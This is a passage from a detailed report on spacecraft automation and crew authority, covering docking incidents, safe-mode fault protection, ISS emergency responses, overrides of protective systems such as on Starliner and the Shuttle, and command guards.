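The joint US-Russian commission behind NASA's report found no single cause but listed factors including a questionable procedure, poor planning and safety review, outdated training, fatigue and weaker braking engines than expected. The commission's account is more convincing than Ryumin's because it also explains why a skilled pilot failed to notice the speed. Oberg (1998), in *Shuttle-Mir's Lessons for the International Space Station*, reports that five of Russia's most experienced rendezvous pilots all crashed when they tried the approach in a realistic simulator. This evidence is weaker than it looks because many of the simulations gave the ship a badly displaced centre of mass, which Ellis says made it harder to control than the real ship.

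In other simulations, many different final manoeuvres avoided the collision, and so did making none. There is no sign in the record of thruster firings that Tsibliyev tried to break off the docking. He seems to have kept trying to correct the approach.

An abort button alone would not have prevented this, because someone still had to know when to press it. An onboard monitor with its own sensors, like the ATV's, could have detected the excess speed much earlier. The commission recommended that crews have range and speed data for such approaches, that the flight engineer assist the commander, and that experimental dockings take place only in contact with mission control. It still accepted TORU for use close to a station.

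### The abandoned docking of Soyuz MS-14

On 24 August 2019, an uncrewed Soyuz capsule, MS-14, came within 100 metres of the International Space Station's Poisk module, but its automated docking system, Kurs, failed to lock on. The capsule had no TORU remote-control equipment, so nobody on the station could steer it. NASASpaceflight (2019) reported that the Russian crew lost sight of it and had to look for it through a window.

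According to SpaceNews, the two cosmonauts overseeing the docking, Alexander Skvortsov and Aleksey Ovchinin, sent the abort command, and the capsule backed away. They could do this without knowing exactly where it was or how fast it was moving. The capsule had stopped closing in because nobody had yet given the command for final approach, so they also had more time than Tsibliyev did. *Russian Soyuz Spacecraft Carrying Humanoid Robot Aborts Docking at Space Station* reports that the capsule settled into an orbit that allowed another attempt every 24 hours.

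Russian engineers suspected a faulty amplifier in the station's Kurs equipment. Another port had working equipment, but a crewed Soyuz was docked there. NASA reported that Skvortsov and two crewmates undocked that Soyuz, backed it about 38 metres away and flew it by hand to Poisk. MS-14 then docked automatically at the free port. The crew did solve the problem by manual piloting, but they did it from inside a working ship, after the abort had given everyone time to plan.

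### Stopping and steering

TORU worked well in March 2026. Progress MS-33, which NASA calls Progress 94, reached orbit on 22 March, but one of its two Kurs antennas failed to unfold. NASA's *Progress Cargo Craft Launches to Resupply Station Crew* (2026) named Sergey Kud-Sverchkov as the cosmonaut who would steer the ship in if engineers could not fix the antenna. The engineers could not fix it, and two days later he docked the ship by TORU from inside the station. It carried about three tons of food, fuel and supplies, according to NASA's *Progress Cargo Craft Docks to Station Resupplying Crew* (2026).

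Kud-Sverchkov had two days' warning. Reuters' *Russian space craft antenna problem forces manual docking with ISS* (2026) quoted the Russian space agency, Roscosmos, as saying that cosmonauts regularly practise manual approaches. Tsibliyev had also known in advance that he would be flying, so warning alone doesn't explain the different results. He was flying an experimental approach from far away, without range data or recent practice.

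Four approaches are too few to measure how safe either kind of command is, and their conditions differed too much for a fair comparison. But the approaches do suggest that a crew needs much less information to protect a station with a stop command than to steer a ship. The station crew could send MS-14 away after losing sight of it. Tsibliyev could see the station on his screen but could not tell how fast the ship he was steering was moving.

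An abort would have kept MS-33 away from the station but would not have delivered its cargo. This is a good reason to keep manual steering through TORU as a backup, provided the crew can still send the ship away when they no longer have enough information to steer. Deciding beforehand when to give up also helps. Russia had such a limit in its one-kilometre rule, but in both 1997 tests controllers planned for Tsibliyev to take over at no less than six times that distance.

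## Safe mode and automatic fault responses

The cosmonauts near Soyuz MS-14 could command it almost instantly, but signals from a probe orbiting Saturn take more than an hour to reach Earth. Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* describes the danger for Cassini, a Saturn probe run by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). If a valve stuck open and gas kept flowing into a fuel tank, the pressure could become catastrophic before controllers saw the first bad reading. Such spacecraft therefore carry fault protection, which is software and backup hardware that respond to failures without human input. Engineers also call it FDIR, for fault detection, isolation and recovery.

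JPL generally gives software this authority only where people could not respond in time. In every case, people on Earth diagnose the failure and return the spacecraft to normal operations.

### From a local fix to safe mode

A fault monitor is a small program that compares a measurement, such as a temperature, with a limit. It often waits for several bad readings in a row before acting, as the Saturn V's computer did. The European standard for operating uncrewed spacecraft, ECSS's *Space segment operability* (2025), forbids monitors from acting on a single reading. ECSS is a joint effort of ESA, national space agencies and European industry.

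The standard requires software to handle each failure at the lowest level it can, and to pass any failure it cannot handle there to the next level up. If a sensor that measures which way the spacecraft is pointing stops responding, the software first repeats its request. If that fails, it switches to a backup sensor. It may not switch back to the first sensor as another local fix, because if both were faulty, it could keep switching forever. If the backup fails too, the software puts the whole spacecraft into safe mode, and the only level above that is the controllers on Earth.

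Each step has more serious consequences than the one before. Repeating a request takes a moment, switching to a backup may use up the only spare, and safe mode stops the mission. ECSS therefore allows safe mode only when a failure affects a critical function of the whole spacecraft.

JPL divides the work similarly. A subsystem such as the radio corrects its own faults if it can do so without disturbing other subsystems, and the main computer handles the rest. This arrangement needs another layer in case the main computer loses power. If one of Cassini's three generators short-circuited, the power subsystem would disconnect all three, turn off nonessential equipment, restore the voltage and switch the essential equipment back on. Once the main computer was running again, it would reconnect the two good generators and start safe mode.

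JPL's designers simplified the problem by assuming that only one fault occurs at a time. If a second alarm comes during a response, the software treats it as a symptom of the first fault. JPL also doesn't usually require protection against design errors or mistaken commands. Such mistakes put two other American probes, NEAR Shoemaker and New Horizons, into safe mode.

### Entering safe mode

NASA's *Fault Protection* describes safing as a general-purpose response. Engineers cannot write a separate remedy for every possible failure, so they write one that should help with most of them. On a typical JPL spacecraft, the software:

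- stops the sequence of commands that is running, which may have caused the fault or may depend on equipment that no longer works;
- turns off everything the spacecraft doesn't need to survive;
- turns the spacecraft to a direction that keeps its temperature safe and, if it runs on solar power, points its panels at the Sun;
- switches to a low-gain antenna, which sends data slowly but doesn't need precise aim;
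- waits for instructions from Earth.

ECSS requires safe mode to reach a stable condition from any starting point. Safe mode may use a few saved facts, such as the position of the Earth, but not values left over from the spacecraft's earlier activity, which could be part of the problem. Once the change to safe mode has begun, only commands sent directly to the hardware may interrupt it.

A spacecraft also has to be able to stay in safe mode for much longer than people need to respond. For deep-space missions, ECSS recommends at least ten days longer than the longest period in which the Sun blocks the radio link. If the spacecraft can't reach safe mode, for example because a solar flare has blinded its star sensors, it falls back to survival mode, which protects it from being lost but may allow only occasional radio contact. Software may keep trying to move the spacecraft from survival mode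 to safe mode, unless controllers have switched that off.

### The command-loss timer

A spacecraft can lose the ability to receive commands without any monitor detecting a fault. Its receiver may have failed, its antenna may point the wrong way, or controllers may have turned off the radio by mistake. JPL protects against this with a command-loss timer, which counts down continuously and resets to its starting value, usually several days, whenever a command arrives. If the timer reaches zero, the software treats the spacecraft as unable to receive commands.

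Cassini's software would then put the spacecraft in safe mode and wait 15 hours for controllers to get through. If they didn't, it would start switching parts of the radio system to their backups, changing antennas and turning the spacecraft. It would make these changes in groups and wait five to seven hours after each group so controllers could try the new arrangement. If nothing worked, it would swap the main computers and begin again. One command from Earth would stop the process and leave the spacecraft in the arrangement that had worked.

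JPL designs its fault responses to switch off after their last step, so that a false alarm can't keep them running. The exception is the command-loss response, which repeats until a command arrives. This makes sense because another attempt can do little more harm to a spacecraft that nobody can command.

The timer runs out whether the spacecraft's receiver is broken, an antenna on the ground is broken, or controllers have had nothing to send. When they have nothing to send, controllers can prevent a false alarm by sending any command in time. A shorter countdown would cause more needless swaps, while a longer one would leave a real fault uncorrected for more days.

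### When stopping is dangerous

Safe mode works in open space because a coasting spacecraft can wait, but a lander cannot. If a lander hovering 100 metres above the Moon shut down its engine, it would hit the ground 11 seconds later at 18 metres per second, about 40 miles an hour. A capsule entering the atmosphere has to keep its heat shield forward and open its parachutes, whatever else has failed. A probe arriving at a planet usually has to fire its engine at the right time for the planet's gravity to capture it. If it waits for instructions from Earth instead, it will probably survive but fly past the planet.

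For such events, according to Morgan, JPL's fault responses must ensure that the critical event happens on time, and the spacecraft's safety has lower priority until it is over. The running commands can continue during a fault response unless it would interfere with them, in which case they stop while it runs. The software then continues the critical sequence automatically, although it doesn't restart an ordinary sequence after cancelling it.

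NEAR Shoemaker's software stopped a critical engine burn because of a false alarm. On 20 December 1998, the probe was due to fire its main engine for 15 minutes to begin catching up with the asteroid Eros. This was the largest of four burns that would have put it into orbit on 10 January. Radio signals took nearly 21 minutes each way, so controllers could not have restarted a failed burn in time.

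The NEAR spacecraft's engine lit and stopped within a fraction of a second. *The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998* (Hoffman, Ebert et al., 1999), the review board's report, traced the stop to a limit on sideways acceleration, meant to detect thrust in the wrong direction. The limit was 0.10 metres per second squared, and the normal jolt of the engine starting probably exceeded 0.15. The engine's only earlier firing, in July 1997, had produced a similar jolt, but the team had not realised that it mattered.

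The software put the probe into safe mode as designed, but the commands it ran after the abort mistakenly left out the one that transferred steering from the large thrusters to the reaction wheels, spinning wheels that turn a spacecraft without using fuel. The thrusters began turning the probe, the software cut their power, and the wheels could not stop the turn before the probe swung past the direction it needed to face. The software then fired the thrusters repeatedly to remove the excess momentum.

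| Time after the abort | Event |
|---|---|
| 37 seconds | Controllers lose contact |
| About 5 minutes | The solar panels are still not facing the Sun, so the software drops to a lower safe mode |
| 38 minutes | The first thruster session to remove momentum begins |
| 59 minutes | The voltage falls too low, and the data recorder switches off and loses its contents |
| About 8.5 hours | The last thruster session begins |
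| 27 hours | Controllers regain contact |

A protective rule that limited how many times the software could switch between NEAR's two control computers may have made things worse. The software switched computers whenever a thruster session lasted five minutes. After five switches, the rule ended the switching, and nothing then limited the length of the sessions. The longest lasted more than 1,000 seconds. The probe lost 29 kilograms of fuel in all, probably most of it in this period. The board could reproduce roughly the first 47 minutes in simulations but never fully explained the rest. NEAR eventually settled into its lowest safe mode with a full battery.

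Controllers had loaded a backup burn for the next day, but the silence lasted too long for them to use it. NEAR flew past Eros on 23 December. A 24-minute burn on 3 January put it on course to return, a second chance that a probe might not have had after missing a planet. By then it was almost a million kilometres from the asteroid, according to Dunham, McAdams and Farquhar in *NEAR Mission Design*. It arrived on 14 February 2000, 13 months late, with little or no fuel beyond what its mission needed.

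The review board thought the software should have ignored the acceleration readings during engine start, or at least used a higher limit then. Either change would have narrowed the protection without removing it. If the engine really had been pushing the probe sideways, stopping the burn would still have been right.

ECSS is stricter than JPL about keeping safe mode available. Under its standard, no planned operation, even a critical one, may require switching safe mode off, and controllers should switch it off only as a last resort. The rule makes sense when a spacecraft can stop and try again, as NEAR did. It is hard to apply to the last seconds of a landing, when there is no safe state to enter. ECSS expects each mission to adapt the standard to its own needs, so a lander's designers could make an exception.

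### Who may resume the mission

Software can be allowed to put a spacecraft into a safe state without being allowed to resume the mission. ECSS (2008), the previous edition of the European standard, defined two levels of autonomy for dealing with faults. At level F1, software isolates the failure, reports it and puts the spacecraft into a safe state. At level F2, it also returns the spacecraft to a working configuration and resumes the mission. ECSS dropped these labels in October 2025. The new edition still lets software recover some functions and carry on, but only people on Earth may start the return from safe mode to normal operations.

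Both editions use a separate scale for normal operations. At E1, controllers run the mission mainly in real time, and at E2 the spacecraft follows a schedule they have loaded. At E3, its software responds to events with procedures written in advance, and at E4 it can replan the mission to reach a goal. A high level on this scale doesn't imply a high level on the other, so an E4 spacecraft could plan its own observations every day and still have to stop and wait for people after a serious fault.

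Leaving safe mode is usually a human decision because it takes more knowledge than entering. The software only has to detect that something is wrong to enter safe mode, but someone should know what went wrong and whether it could happen again before the spacecraft leaves it. Waiting also does little harm in most phases of a mission, since a spacecraft can stay in safe mode for days or weeks.

New Horizons, NASA's probe to Pluto, entered safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before its only flyby. Its computer was compressing data while receiving the commands for the flyby, and the two jobs together overloaded it, according to Science News' *New Horizons recovers from overload, is on track for Pluto flyby* (2015). The software switched to the backup computer, put the probe in safe mode and radioed Earth. Controllers lost contact at 1:54 p.m. Eastern time and regained it at 3:15 p.m., Sky & Telescope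 (2015) reported.

The cause was a timing flaw in the commands people had sent, and NASA found no hardware or software fault. Engineers confirmed that they had planned no similar operation for the rest of the flyby. Software that resumed the old sequence by itself might have caused the same overload again.

Signals took nine hours to travel to New Horizons and back, but the probe left safe mode on 5 July. Alan Stern, the mission's chief scientist, decided not to resume observations until 7 July, when the flyby commands were due to start, SpaceNews reported. The team could accept losing a few days of distant views. If the same thing had happened on 14 July, the nine-hour delay alone would have made the team miss the closest views of Pluto, because the probe could not turn back.

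### Fire, pressure loss and ammonia on the space station

A crewed station can't turn off most of its equipment and wait. On 11 December 2013, one of the International Space Station's two external cooling loops shut down, and about half the equipment in the American segment lost its normal cooling. Controllers had to switch some critical equipment to another cooling source because it could have overheated within minutes, according to NASA's *The International Space Station* (2018).

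The station's automatic responses are therefore more limited than a probe's safe mode. They cover fire, rapid loss of pressure and toxic air. *International Space Station (ISS) Automated Safing Responses to Fire Emergencies* (2003) describes their purpose as aiding the crew. In a fire or a toxic leak, the software stops the fans and closes the ventilation between modules to slow the spread of smoke or gas. A sensor, a crew member or mission control can set off the alarm that starts this response.

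Tobias and McMillan (2023) report in *Evolution of Hardware and Philosophy of Emergency Response Actions* that when the cabin loses pressure, the software closes every valve that leads outside, in case one of them is the leak. It stops the fans so that the crew may be able to hear escaping air, and stops adding gas to the cabin so that they can measure the leak accurately. It also turns off equipment that low pressure could damage.

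The crew do the rest. They gather near their return vehicles, put out fires, look for leaks and close hatches. They must also be able to respond without the station's computers or mission control, because the emergency might cut off either one. They carry printed procedures and learn to calculate by hand how long they have before the pressure becomes too low:

*t* = (*P* / *r*) · ln(*P* / *Pₘ*)

Here *P* is the current pressure, *r* is how fast it is falling, and *Pₘ* is the lowest acceptable pressure, 490 millimetres of mercury. The formula uses a logarithm because a leak slows down as the pressure drops. If the pressure is a normal 760 millimetres and is falling by 2 millimetres a minute, the crew have about 167 minutes. If they close a hatch that halves the volume and the leak is on their side, the pressure there falls twice as fast and they have about 83 minutes. When ten minutes remain,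 they stop searching and retreat behind a hatch or into their return vehicles.

The crew would have about 14 hours to respond to a quarter-inch hole but only about 50 seconds for an eight-inch one. The software can save time by closing valves and stopping fans at once, which does little harm if the alarm is false. People still decide which module to give up and whether to leave the station, and those decisions would be much harder to undo.

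Orion's crew would have fewer choices. Their capsule has about 2 percent of the station's volume and no separate compartment to retreat to. They also can't return to Earth quickly from the Moon, so they would have to make the cabin safe again.

### The false ammonia alarm of January 2015

An ammonia leak is the most dangerous toxic leak on the station and the only one the station detects automatically. Ammonia carries heat away outside the American segment, and in the heat exchangers only a thin barrier separates it from the water that cools the cabin equipment. If the barrier broke, ammonia could enter the cabin and kill the crew within seconds. The Russian segment has no ammonia system, so the crew respond to a leak by going there and closing the hatch.

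The alarm for this leak went off at 2:49 a.m. Houston time on 14 January 2015. NASA's *New Book Offers Inside Look at Station Flight Controllers* reports that the software immediately stopped the fans and closed the vents between modules. The three people working in the American segment put on masks, joined three cosmonauts in the Russian segment and closed the hatch. They tested the air there and found no ammonia.

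The astronauts later returned to the American laboratory but evacuated again because rising air pressure suggested there might still be a danger, according to The Moscow Times' *ISS Astronauts Leave Russian Segment After Ammonia Warning Proven False* (2015). Flight controllers looked for other signs they would expect from a leak and did not find them. They started a pump in one of the station's internal cooling loops as a further check, and eventually established that no ammonia had escaped.

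NASA says the crew could return after nine hours, but CBS News' *Computer glitch briefly triggers fears of ISS ammonia leak* (2015) says the hatch reopened at 3:05 p.m. Eastern time, more than eleven hours after the alarm. NASA may have counted from the second evacuation.

A temporary error in a computer that relays data probably caused the false alarm, and controllers cleared it by restarting the computer, according to Universe Today's *Astronauts Safely Back inside US Space Station Segment*. The crew lost most of a working day, a minor loss given that the same response could have saved their lives if the leak had been real.

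The alarm was convincing partly because several readings seemed to agree. *False Alarm Sends USOS ISS Crewmembers to Russian Segment* reports that four measurements were off the scale. But if one faulty computer produced all four, they would have counted as only one cue under Apollo's rule for manual aborts. The crew's air measurement was more independent, but it could only show that the air was safe on the Russian side of the hatch, so controllers needed other evidence about the American side before they could let the crew return.

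## Overriding and guarding protective systems

The false ammonia alarm did the station's crew little harm, because they could do without fans and open vents for a few hours. Other protective systems shut down equipment that a crew may need to survive, such as an engine. If such a system acts on a false reading, someone has to be able to overrule it. But a person who overrules it wrongly exposes the crew to the danger the system guards against, and one mistimed command can destroy a vehicle that was working properly.

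### A healthy engine shuts down

Each of the Space Shuttle's three main engines had a computer that shut the engine down if certain measurements crossed a limit. One measurement was the temperature of the gas leaving the turbine that drove the high-pressure fuel pump. An overheating turbine can break apart and wreck whatever is around it, so a prompt shutdown was usually safer.

Two sensors measured this temperature on each engine. On 29 July 1985, about three and a half minutes after Challenger lifted off on mission STS-51-F, one of the centre engine's sensors failed, leaving the computer dependent on the other. About two minutes later, the second sensor also failed and gave a false high reading, so the computer shut down the healthy engine.

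Challenger was already going fast enough to reach orbit on its other two engines, though a lower orbit than planned. About eight minutes after liftoff, a sensor of the same kind failed on the right engine, and the reading from that engine's other sensor was close to the shutdown limit. Losing a second engine could have kept Challenger from reaching orbit and killed its seven crew members. Jenny Howard, who was monitoring the engines from Houston, recommended switching off the automatic shutdown. The crew set a cockpit switch to "inhibit", both engines kept running, and the mission lasted almost eight days.

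Sensors of this kind had just failed on another engine, so the new reading was more likely than usual to be false. The Shuttle also had no engine to spare. A simple model shows how much the number of remaining engines matters. Let *p* be the chance that the engine really is overheating, *E* the crew's chance of dying if an overheating engine keeps running, and *L* their chance of dying if the engine stops. With the automatic shutdown on, the engine stops whether or not the reading is true, so the risk is *L*. With it off, the risk is *p* · *E*. Switching it off is safer when

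*p* < *L* / *E*

Suppose *E* is 0.5. While all three engines are running, losing one late in the climb might carry a risk of only 0.005, so the crew should leave the protection on unless the chance of real overheating is below 1 percent. With two engines running, losing another might carry a risk of 0.25, so the crew should switch the protection off even if the chance of overheating is as high as 49 percent. These figures are illustrative, but they show that the right response to the same reading can be the opposite depending on how many engines are running. A temperature limit for one engine doesn't account for the others, so engineers have to add that information to the software beforehand, or someone has to apply it during the flight.

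### Starliner loses its thrusters

On 6 June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule approached the International Space Station carrying its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams. It steered with small thrusters on its service module, the section behind the cabin. Its fault protection software (FDIR) stopped using any thruster that seemed to have failed.

Two of Starliner's rear-facing thrusters dropped out first, according to Buntz (2025) in *Newly revealed details on Boeing Starliner’s mission highlight systemic engineering challenges*. One more failure could then leave the capsule without full control, the ability to move in any direction and turn about any axis. Flight rules called for breaking off the approach at that point. More thrusters dropped out, bringing the total to five. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) reports that the capsule could no longer move forward, toward the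 station, and had less control over its pitch and yaw. It could not dock in that condition, and Wilmore doubted that it could return to Earth.

Williams described what followed in NASA's *A Record-Breaking Astronaut* (2025), a podcast interview. Controllers asked the crew to take manual control, and Wilmore flew the capsule by hand for more than an hour, moving it from 260 metres to 200 metres from the station. The missing thrust helped in one respect, because the capsule could not speed up toward the station, which Williams compared to having the brakes on.

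Controllers in Houston then overrode the software by restarting the thrusters it had disabled. Before each restart they told Wilmore to take his hands off the controls, presumably so that moving the stick would not fire thrusters during the test. During each restart Starliner coasted near the station with nobody steering, and Wilmore took the controls again afterward. Controllers recovered four of the five thrusters this way, enough to restore full control.

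At 200 metres from the station, the crew gave control back to the automatic system, which docked the capsule. Williams recalled a sinking feeling on giving up control, because manual flying was working and the handover might fail. Controllers had chosen a distance that left the crew room to take over again, and there was another stopping point at 10 metres.

Clause 4.4.2 gives the crew the power to override automation, but on Starliner the ground used that power while the crew held the capsule steady. This division of work made sense because Wilmore had both hands on the controls and Williams was on the radio. It depended on a good radio link and on everyone knowing who was in control at each moment.

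The thrusters really were performing badly, so the software had not simply misread its sensors, as the Shuttle's engine computer had. NASA's investigators, whose findings SpaceQ (2026) reproduces, said the most probable causes were oxidiser partly turning to vapour, Teflon seals bulging into the valves and restricting the flow, and the demands of the control software's firing requests. Disabling any one thruster was therefore defensible, but a weak thruster is better than none when the vehicle has lost control. Fault protection that checks each thruster separately can disable five of them, each for a good reason, and leave the crew worse off than if it had disabled none.

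Investigators found that manual flying did not specifically contribute to the software's shutdowns of Starliner's thrusters. Buntz had reported earlier, in April 2025, that engineers suspected repeated firings had caused the failures, particularly firings under manual control in direct sunlight. If manual flying had caused them, Starliner would be strong evidence against letting crews take over. In Boeing's *CFT Commander Rates Starliner Handling of Manual Flying Tests* (2024), Wilmore praised how the capsule handled by hand, even with five thrusters out of use. His praise is consistent with the investigators' finding but doesn't test it, because a capsule can handle well while its thrusters are overheating.

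### Apollo 14's faulty abort switch

A computer that obeys every human command will also obey a faulty switch that sends the same signal. On 5 February 1971, Alan Shepard and Edgar Mitchell were orbiting the Moon in Apollo 14's lander when controllers noticed that its computer was receiving an abort signal, though neither man had pressed the abort button. The signal disappeared when the astronauts tapped the panel, then came back. Engineers suspected that a loose bit of metal inside the switch was closing the circuit.

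The signal did no harm in orbit, because the computer would act on it only during the descent. If it had returned then, the computer would have stopped the landing and sent the lander back to orbit. Shepard and Mitchell would probably have survived, but they would have lost the landing and performed a risky manoeuvre for no reason.

Don Eyles, a programmer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found a solution in about two hours. The computer ignored the abort button if an abort program was already running. Before starting the engine, the crew could enter a false program number to make the computer treat an abort as already under way. Once the engine was burning, they would turn off the check for the abort signal and restore the correct number. Controllers read the changes to the crew by radio, and Mitchell typed them in. The change interfered with the automatic throttle, so the crew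 had to raise the engine's thrust by hand.

Blocking the false abort signal also meant that, for the rest of the descent, the abort button could not start an abort through the main computer. In an emergency, the crew would have had to type in a command or switch to the backup guidance system, and either would have taken longer than pressing a button. They accepted this because a false abort had become much more likely than a real need for one. They also had time to rehearse the alternative. The typing was risky too, since a wrong entry could have disrupted the landing program, and programmers later gave Apollo crews a simpler way to make the computer ignore the switch.

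### SpaceShipTwo's tail unlocks too early

SpaceShipTwo was a rocket plane that Scaled Composites built to carry Virgin Galactic's passengers on short trips into space. Its tail, which Scaled called the feather, could swing upward to slow the vehicle as it fell back into the atmosphere. To raise the feather, the crew first unlocked it and then used a separate control to move it.

On a test flight on 31 October 2014, the copilot, Michael Alsbury, was supposed to unlock the tail at 1.4 times the speed of sound, but he unlocked it just after the vehicle passed 0.8. Near the speed of sound, the air pushed the tail upward harder than its actuators could resist. The tail swung up although nobody had commanded it to, and the vehicle broke apart. Alsbury died, and the pilot, Peter Siebold, was badly hurt.

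The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in its 2015 accident report that the probable cause was Scaled's failure to consider and protect against the possibility that a single human error could destroy the vehicle. Alsbury unlocked the tail early because of time pressure, and because of vibration and acceleration that he had not felt recently. Scaled had assumed that trained pilots would operate the tail correctly every time. The Federal Aviation Administration, which licensed the test flights, had waived its requirements for analysing human error, although Scaled had not asked for a waiver.

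A tail that would not unlock could be deadly on the way down, so the crew unlocked it during the climb, while they could still shut off the engine and avoid going too high. If it was still locked at 1.8 times the speed of sound, they had to end the burn. The procedure protected against unlocking too late, but nothing physically prevented the crew from doing it too early. Virgin Galactic later added a device that keeps the lock from opening during the dangerous part of the flight.

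### Guards against mistaken commands

NASA's rules would have required more protection than SpaceShipTwo had, but they did not apply to a private test flight. Clause 4.3.3 of NASA's human-rating standard requires a crewed system to tolerate at least one inadvertent operator action without a catastrophe. NASA counts ground controllers as operators and requires an analysis of possible human errors to show that the design complies. Its definition of human error includes actions at the wrong time or in the wrong order, which describes Alsbury's mistake well.

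More detailed rules for safety-critical and mission-critical software appear in NASA's *SWE-134*, part of the agency's software engineering requirements. Several of them match safeguards that IAASS requires and the human-rating standard lacks. Under SWE-134:

- an operator must take at least two independent actions to override a software function;
- the software must check that the necessary conditions hold before it carries out a safety-critical command;
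- it must reject a command that arrives out of sequence if carrying it out could cause a hazard;
- no single action or software event may start an identified hazard.

Requiring two actions to send a dangerous command protects mainly against slips, such as bumping a switch or pressing the wrong button. NASA advises using different kinds of input, such as a touchscreen and a physical button, because someone who has to press the same button twice may do it out of habit. Suppose an operator slips once in 1,000 opportunities and mistakenly believes a dangerous command is correct once in 5,000. With one action, the command is sent in error about 12 times in 10,000. With two independent actions, slips almost never send the command, but an operator who believes it is correct will complete both steps, so about 2 errors in 10,000 remain, and a third action would remove almost none of them.

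Alsbury moved the lock handle deliberately, so a second switch might not have saved him. A check on the vehicle's speed would have, because it does not depend on what the pilot believes. A broken speed sensor could make this check fail and keep the tail locked when the crew need it unlocked. On SpaceShipTwo the crew could usually have tolerated this, because they would have found the tail locked in time to end the burn. Crews need a way to override the check where wrongly blocking a command could kill them, and the two-action rule is a reasonable guard for that override.

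Arm-then-fire controls divide a dangerous command into a step that prepares the equipment and a step that uses it. Range safety systems, for example, have separate "arm" and "fire" commands for destroying a rocket. Separating the steps gives people time to notice a mistake and disarm, but only if the armed state is safe. SpaceShipTwo similarly had separate controls for unlocking and raising the tail. Near the speed of sound, however, aerodynamic forces could raise the tail once it was unlocked, so unlocking alone was enough to destroy the vehicle. Designers therefore have to check that arming is harmless in every phase of flight when a person could do it.

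Clause 4.3.4 requires the same tolerance of a mistaken action after any single system failure. This is harder to meet, because a failure can make an otherwise harmless command fatal. For example, if one of a spacecraft's two control systems has already failed, a crew member who switches off the other by mistake leaves the spacecraft with no control. People are also more likely to make such mistakes when they are busy dealing with a failure.

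NASA's *HR-34*, a handbook entry on this clause, recommends making the guard stronger as backups disappear. One command may switch off a control system while a backup is available, but switching off the last system should take two independent commands. The operator should see a warning that describes the consequence, and the software should first check the state of the backup. Designers could apply the same idea to fault protection. Software could take the first weak thruster out of use by itself. When removing a weak thruster would leave the vehicle without full control, the software could instead keep using it or, if there is time for an answer, ask the crew.

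The handbook also suggests blocking some commands entirely on a damaged vehicle, such as a propulsion shutdown when the backup is compromised. An absolute block sometimes goes too far. If the last working propulsion system is leaking onto something hot, shutting it down may be the only way to save the crew. Requiring two deliberate commands, with a clear warning between them, would prevent most accidents and still leave the crew that choice.

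Guards take time to get past, so if confirming an override takes five seconds and the harm arrives in three, the override comes too late. SWE-134 requires software to respond to abnormal conditions quickly enough to prevent a hazard, and designers should hold the controls that people use to the same standard. It therefore makes sense to put the heaviest guards on commands that remove protection and lighter ones on commands that get people out of danger. For example, an astronaut can pull and twist Crew Dragon's escape handle in one quick movement. A control that is too easy to trigger is also a hazard, as Apollo 14's switch showed.

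### Setting aside a flight rule

Flight rules guard against poor decisions under pressure, because people write them when they have time to think. The decision to continue Starliner's approach went against one. NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman later praised this decision in a letter to staff, saying that "flight rules were appropriately challenged" (NASASpaceflight, 2026). In the same letter, he criticised years of decisions in which NASA had accepted problems with the capsule. Both kinds of exception involved the same thrusters.

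Breaking off an approach protects the crew if the ship can leave safely. Europe's ATV cargo ship had separate thrusters for its escape, but Starliner would have had to back away with the thrusters that were failing. NASA's investigators concluded that backing off for another attempt, or returning to Earth immediately, could have made the thruster problems worse and brought a "higher risk to loss of life". Docking gave the crew a safe place to stay while engineers studied the failures. Before the capsule's return, NASA's head of space operations, Ken Bowersox, said the agency did not know how much Starliner could use its thrusters on the way home before having problems, according to The Space Review.

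The investigators had months of data, while controllers had to decide without knowing why the thrusters were failing. Their decision was still reasonable given what they knew. The capsule was more than 200 metres away and could not accelerate toward the station, and Wilmore could hold it steady. Controllers could see the result of each restart before trying the next, and they did not have to commit to docking until they had recovered enough thrusters. Isaacman warned that the outcome could have been very different if the thrusters had not come back, so the controllers' stepwise approach and the danger of the alternative are better evidence that the decision was right than the successful docking alone.

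The decisions before launch look much worse. Tests before Starliner's first uncrewed flight, in 2019, had shown that its thrusters could get hotter than engineers had qualified them for. Ten thrusters failed on that flight after a clock error made them fire too much, and three failed on the second uncrewed flight in 2022. According to Isaacman, investigators often stopped at the immediate cause or accepted a failure as an unexplained anomaly. NASA then accepted the thruster risk for the crewed flight without resolving the heat problem.

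This is drift, in which people accept a departure from the rules, nothing terrible happens, and the departure becomes the new standard. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called it the normalisation of deviance in her study of the 1986 Challenger accident. Schedule pressure contributed to this drift on Starliner. In the five years before the crewed flight, the program spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch date. NASA also wanted a second company that could carry astronauts, and witnesses described a belief that the program's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. After the docking, some people involved felt they had to prove the capsule unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe.

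Before launch, NASA could safely wait, but near the station every option carried serious risk. An exception should therefore require much stronger evidence on the ground than in an emergency. The 1997 docking tests at Mir did not meet this standard, because controllers planned in advance for a cosmonaut to take over far beyond the usual one-kilometre limit. Schirra's decision not to eject from Gemini 6A meets it more easily, since ejecting might have killed both men.

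A flight director who sets aside a crew safety rule should also be able to explain why following it would make the crew less safe. Controllers could make that case for Starliner's approach. It is much harder to make for launching with poorly understood thrusters, because the launch mostly benefited the schedule and the program. The approach decision also ended at docking, while the accepted thruster risk carried over from one flight to the next.

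Even a good exception can become normal practice if nobody examines it afterwards. NASA did not declare a mishap after the docking, and the program at first investigated itself. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, argued that declaring one early would have made it much clearer who had authority to decide how the crew would return. In February 2026, NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, because of the lost manoeuvrability near the station and the financial damage.

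NASA was more cautious about the journey home. Some people wanted Wilmore and Williams to return in Starliner, but Williams said she and Wilmore did not think engineers had done all the work they could before putting a crew back in it. The capsule returned empty in September 2024 and landed safely, but a thruster on its crew module failed during the descent. That left only one thruster for that axis of control, and losing it would have killed anyone on board.

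Isaacman said NASA would not fly another crew on Starliner until engineers had understood and corrected the causes and fully qualified the propulsion system. According to Wall (2026), in *Boeing's Starliner won't launch astronauts until 2028*, the next crewed flight will not take place before 2028, and NASA does not know when it will certify the capsule to carry people. The agency has nevertheless kept the program going. *NASA, Boeing Share Update on Commercial Starliner Development Plans* (Dodson, 2026) announced in September that NASA plans more crewed missions and certification of a new rocket.

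## Ground and crew authority when communication is slow or lost

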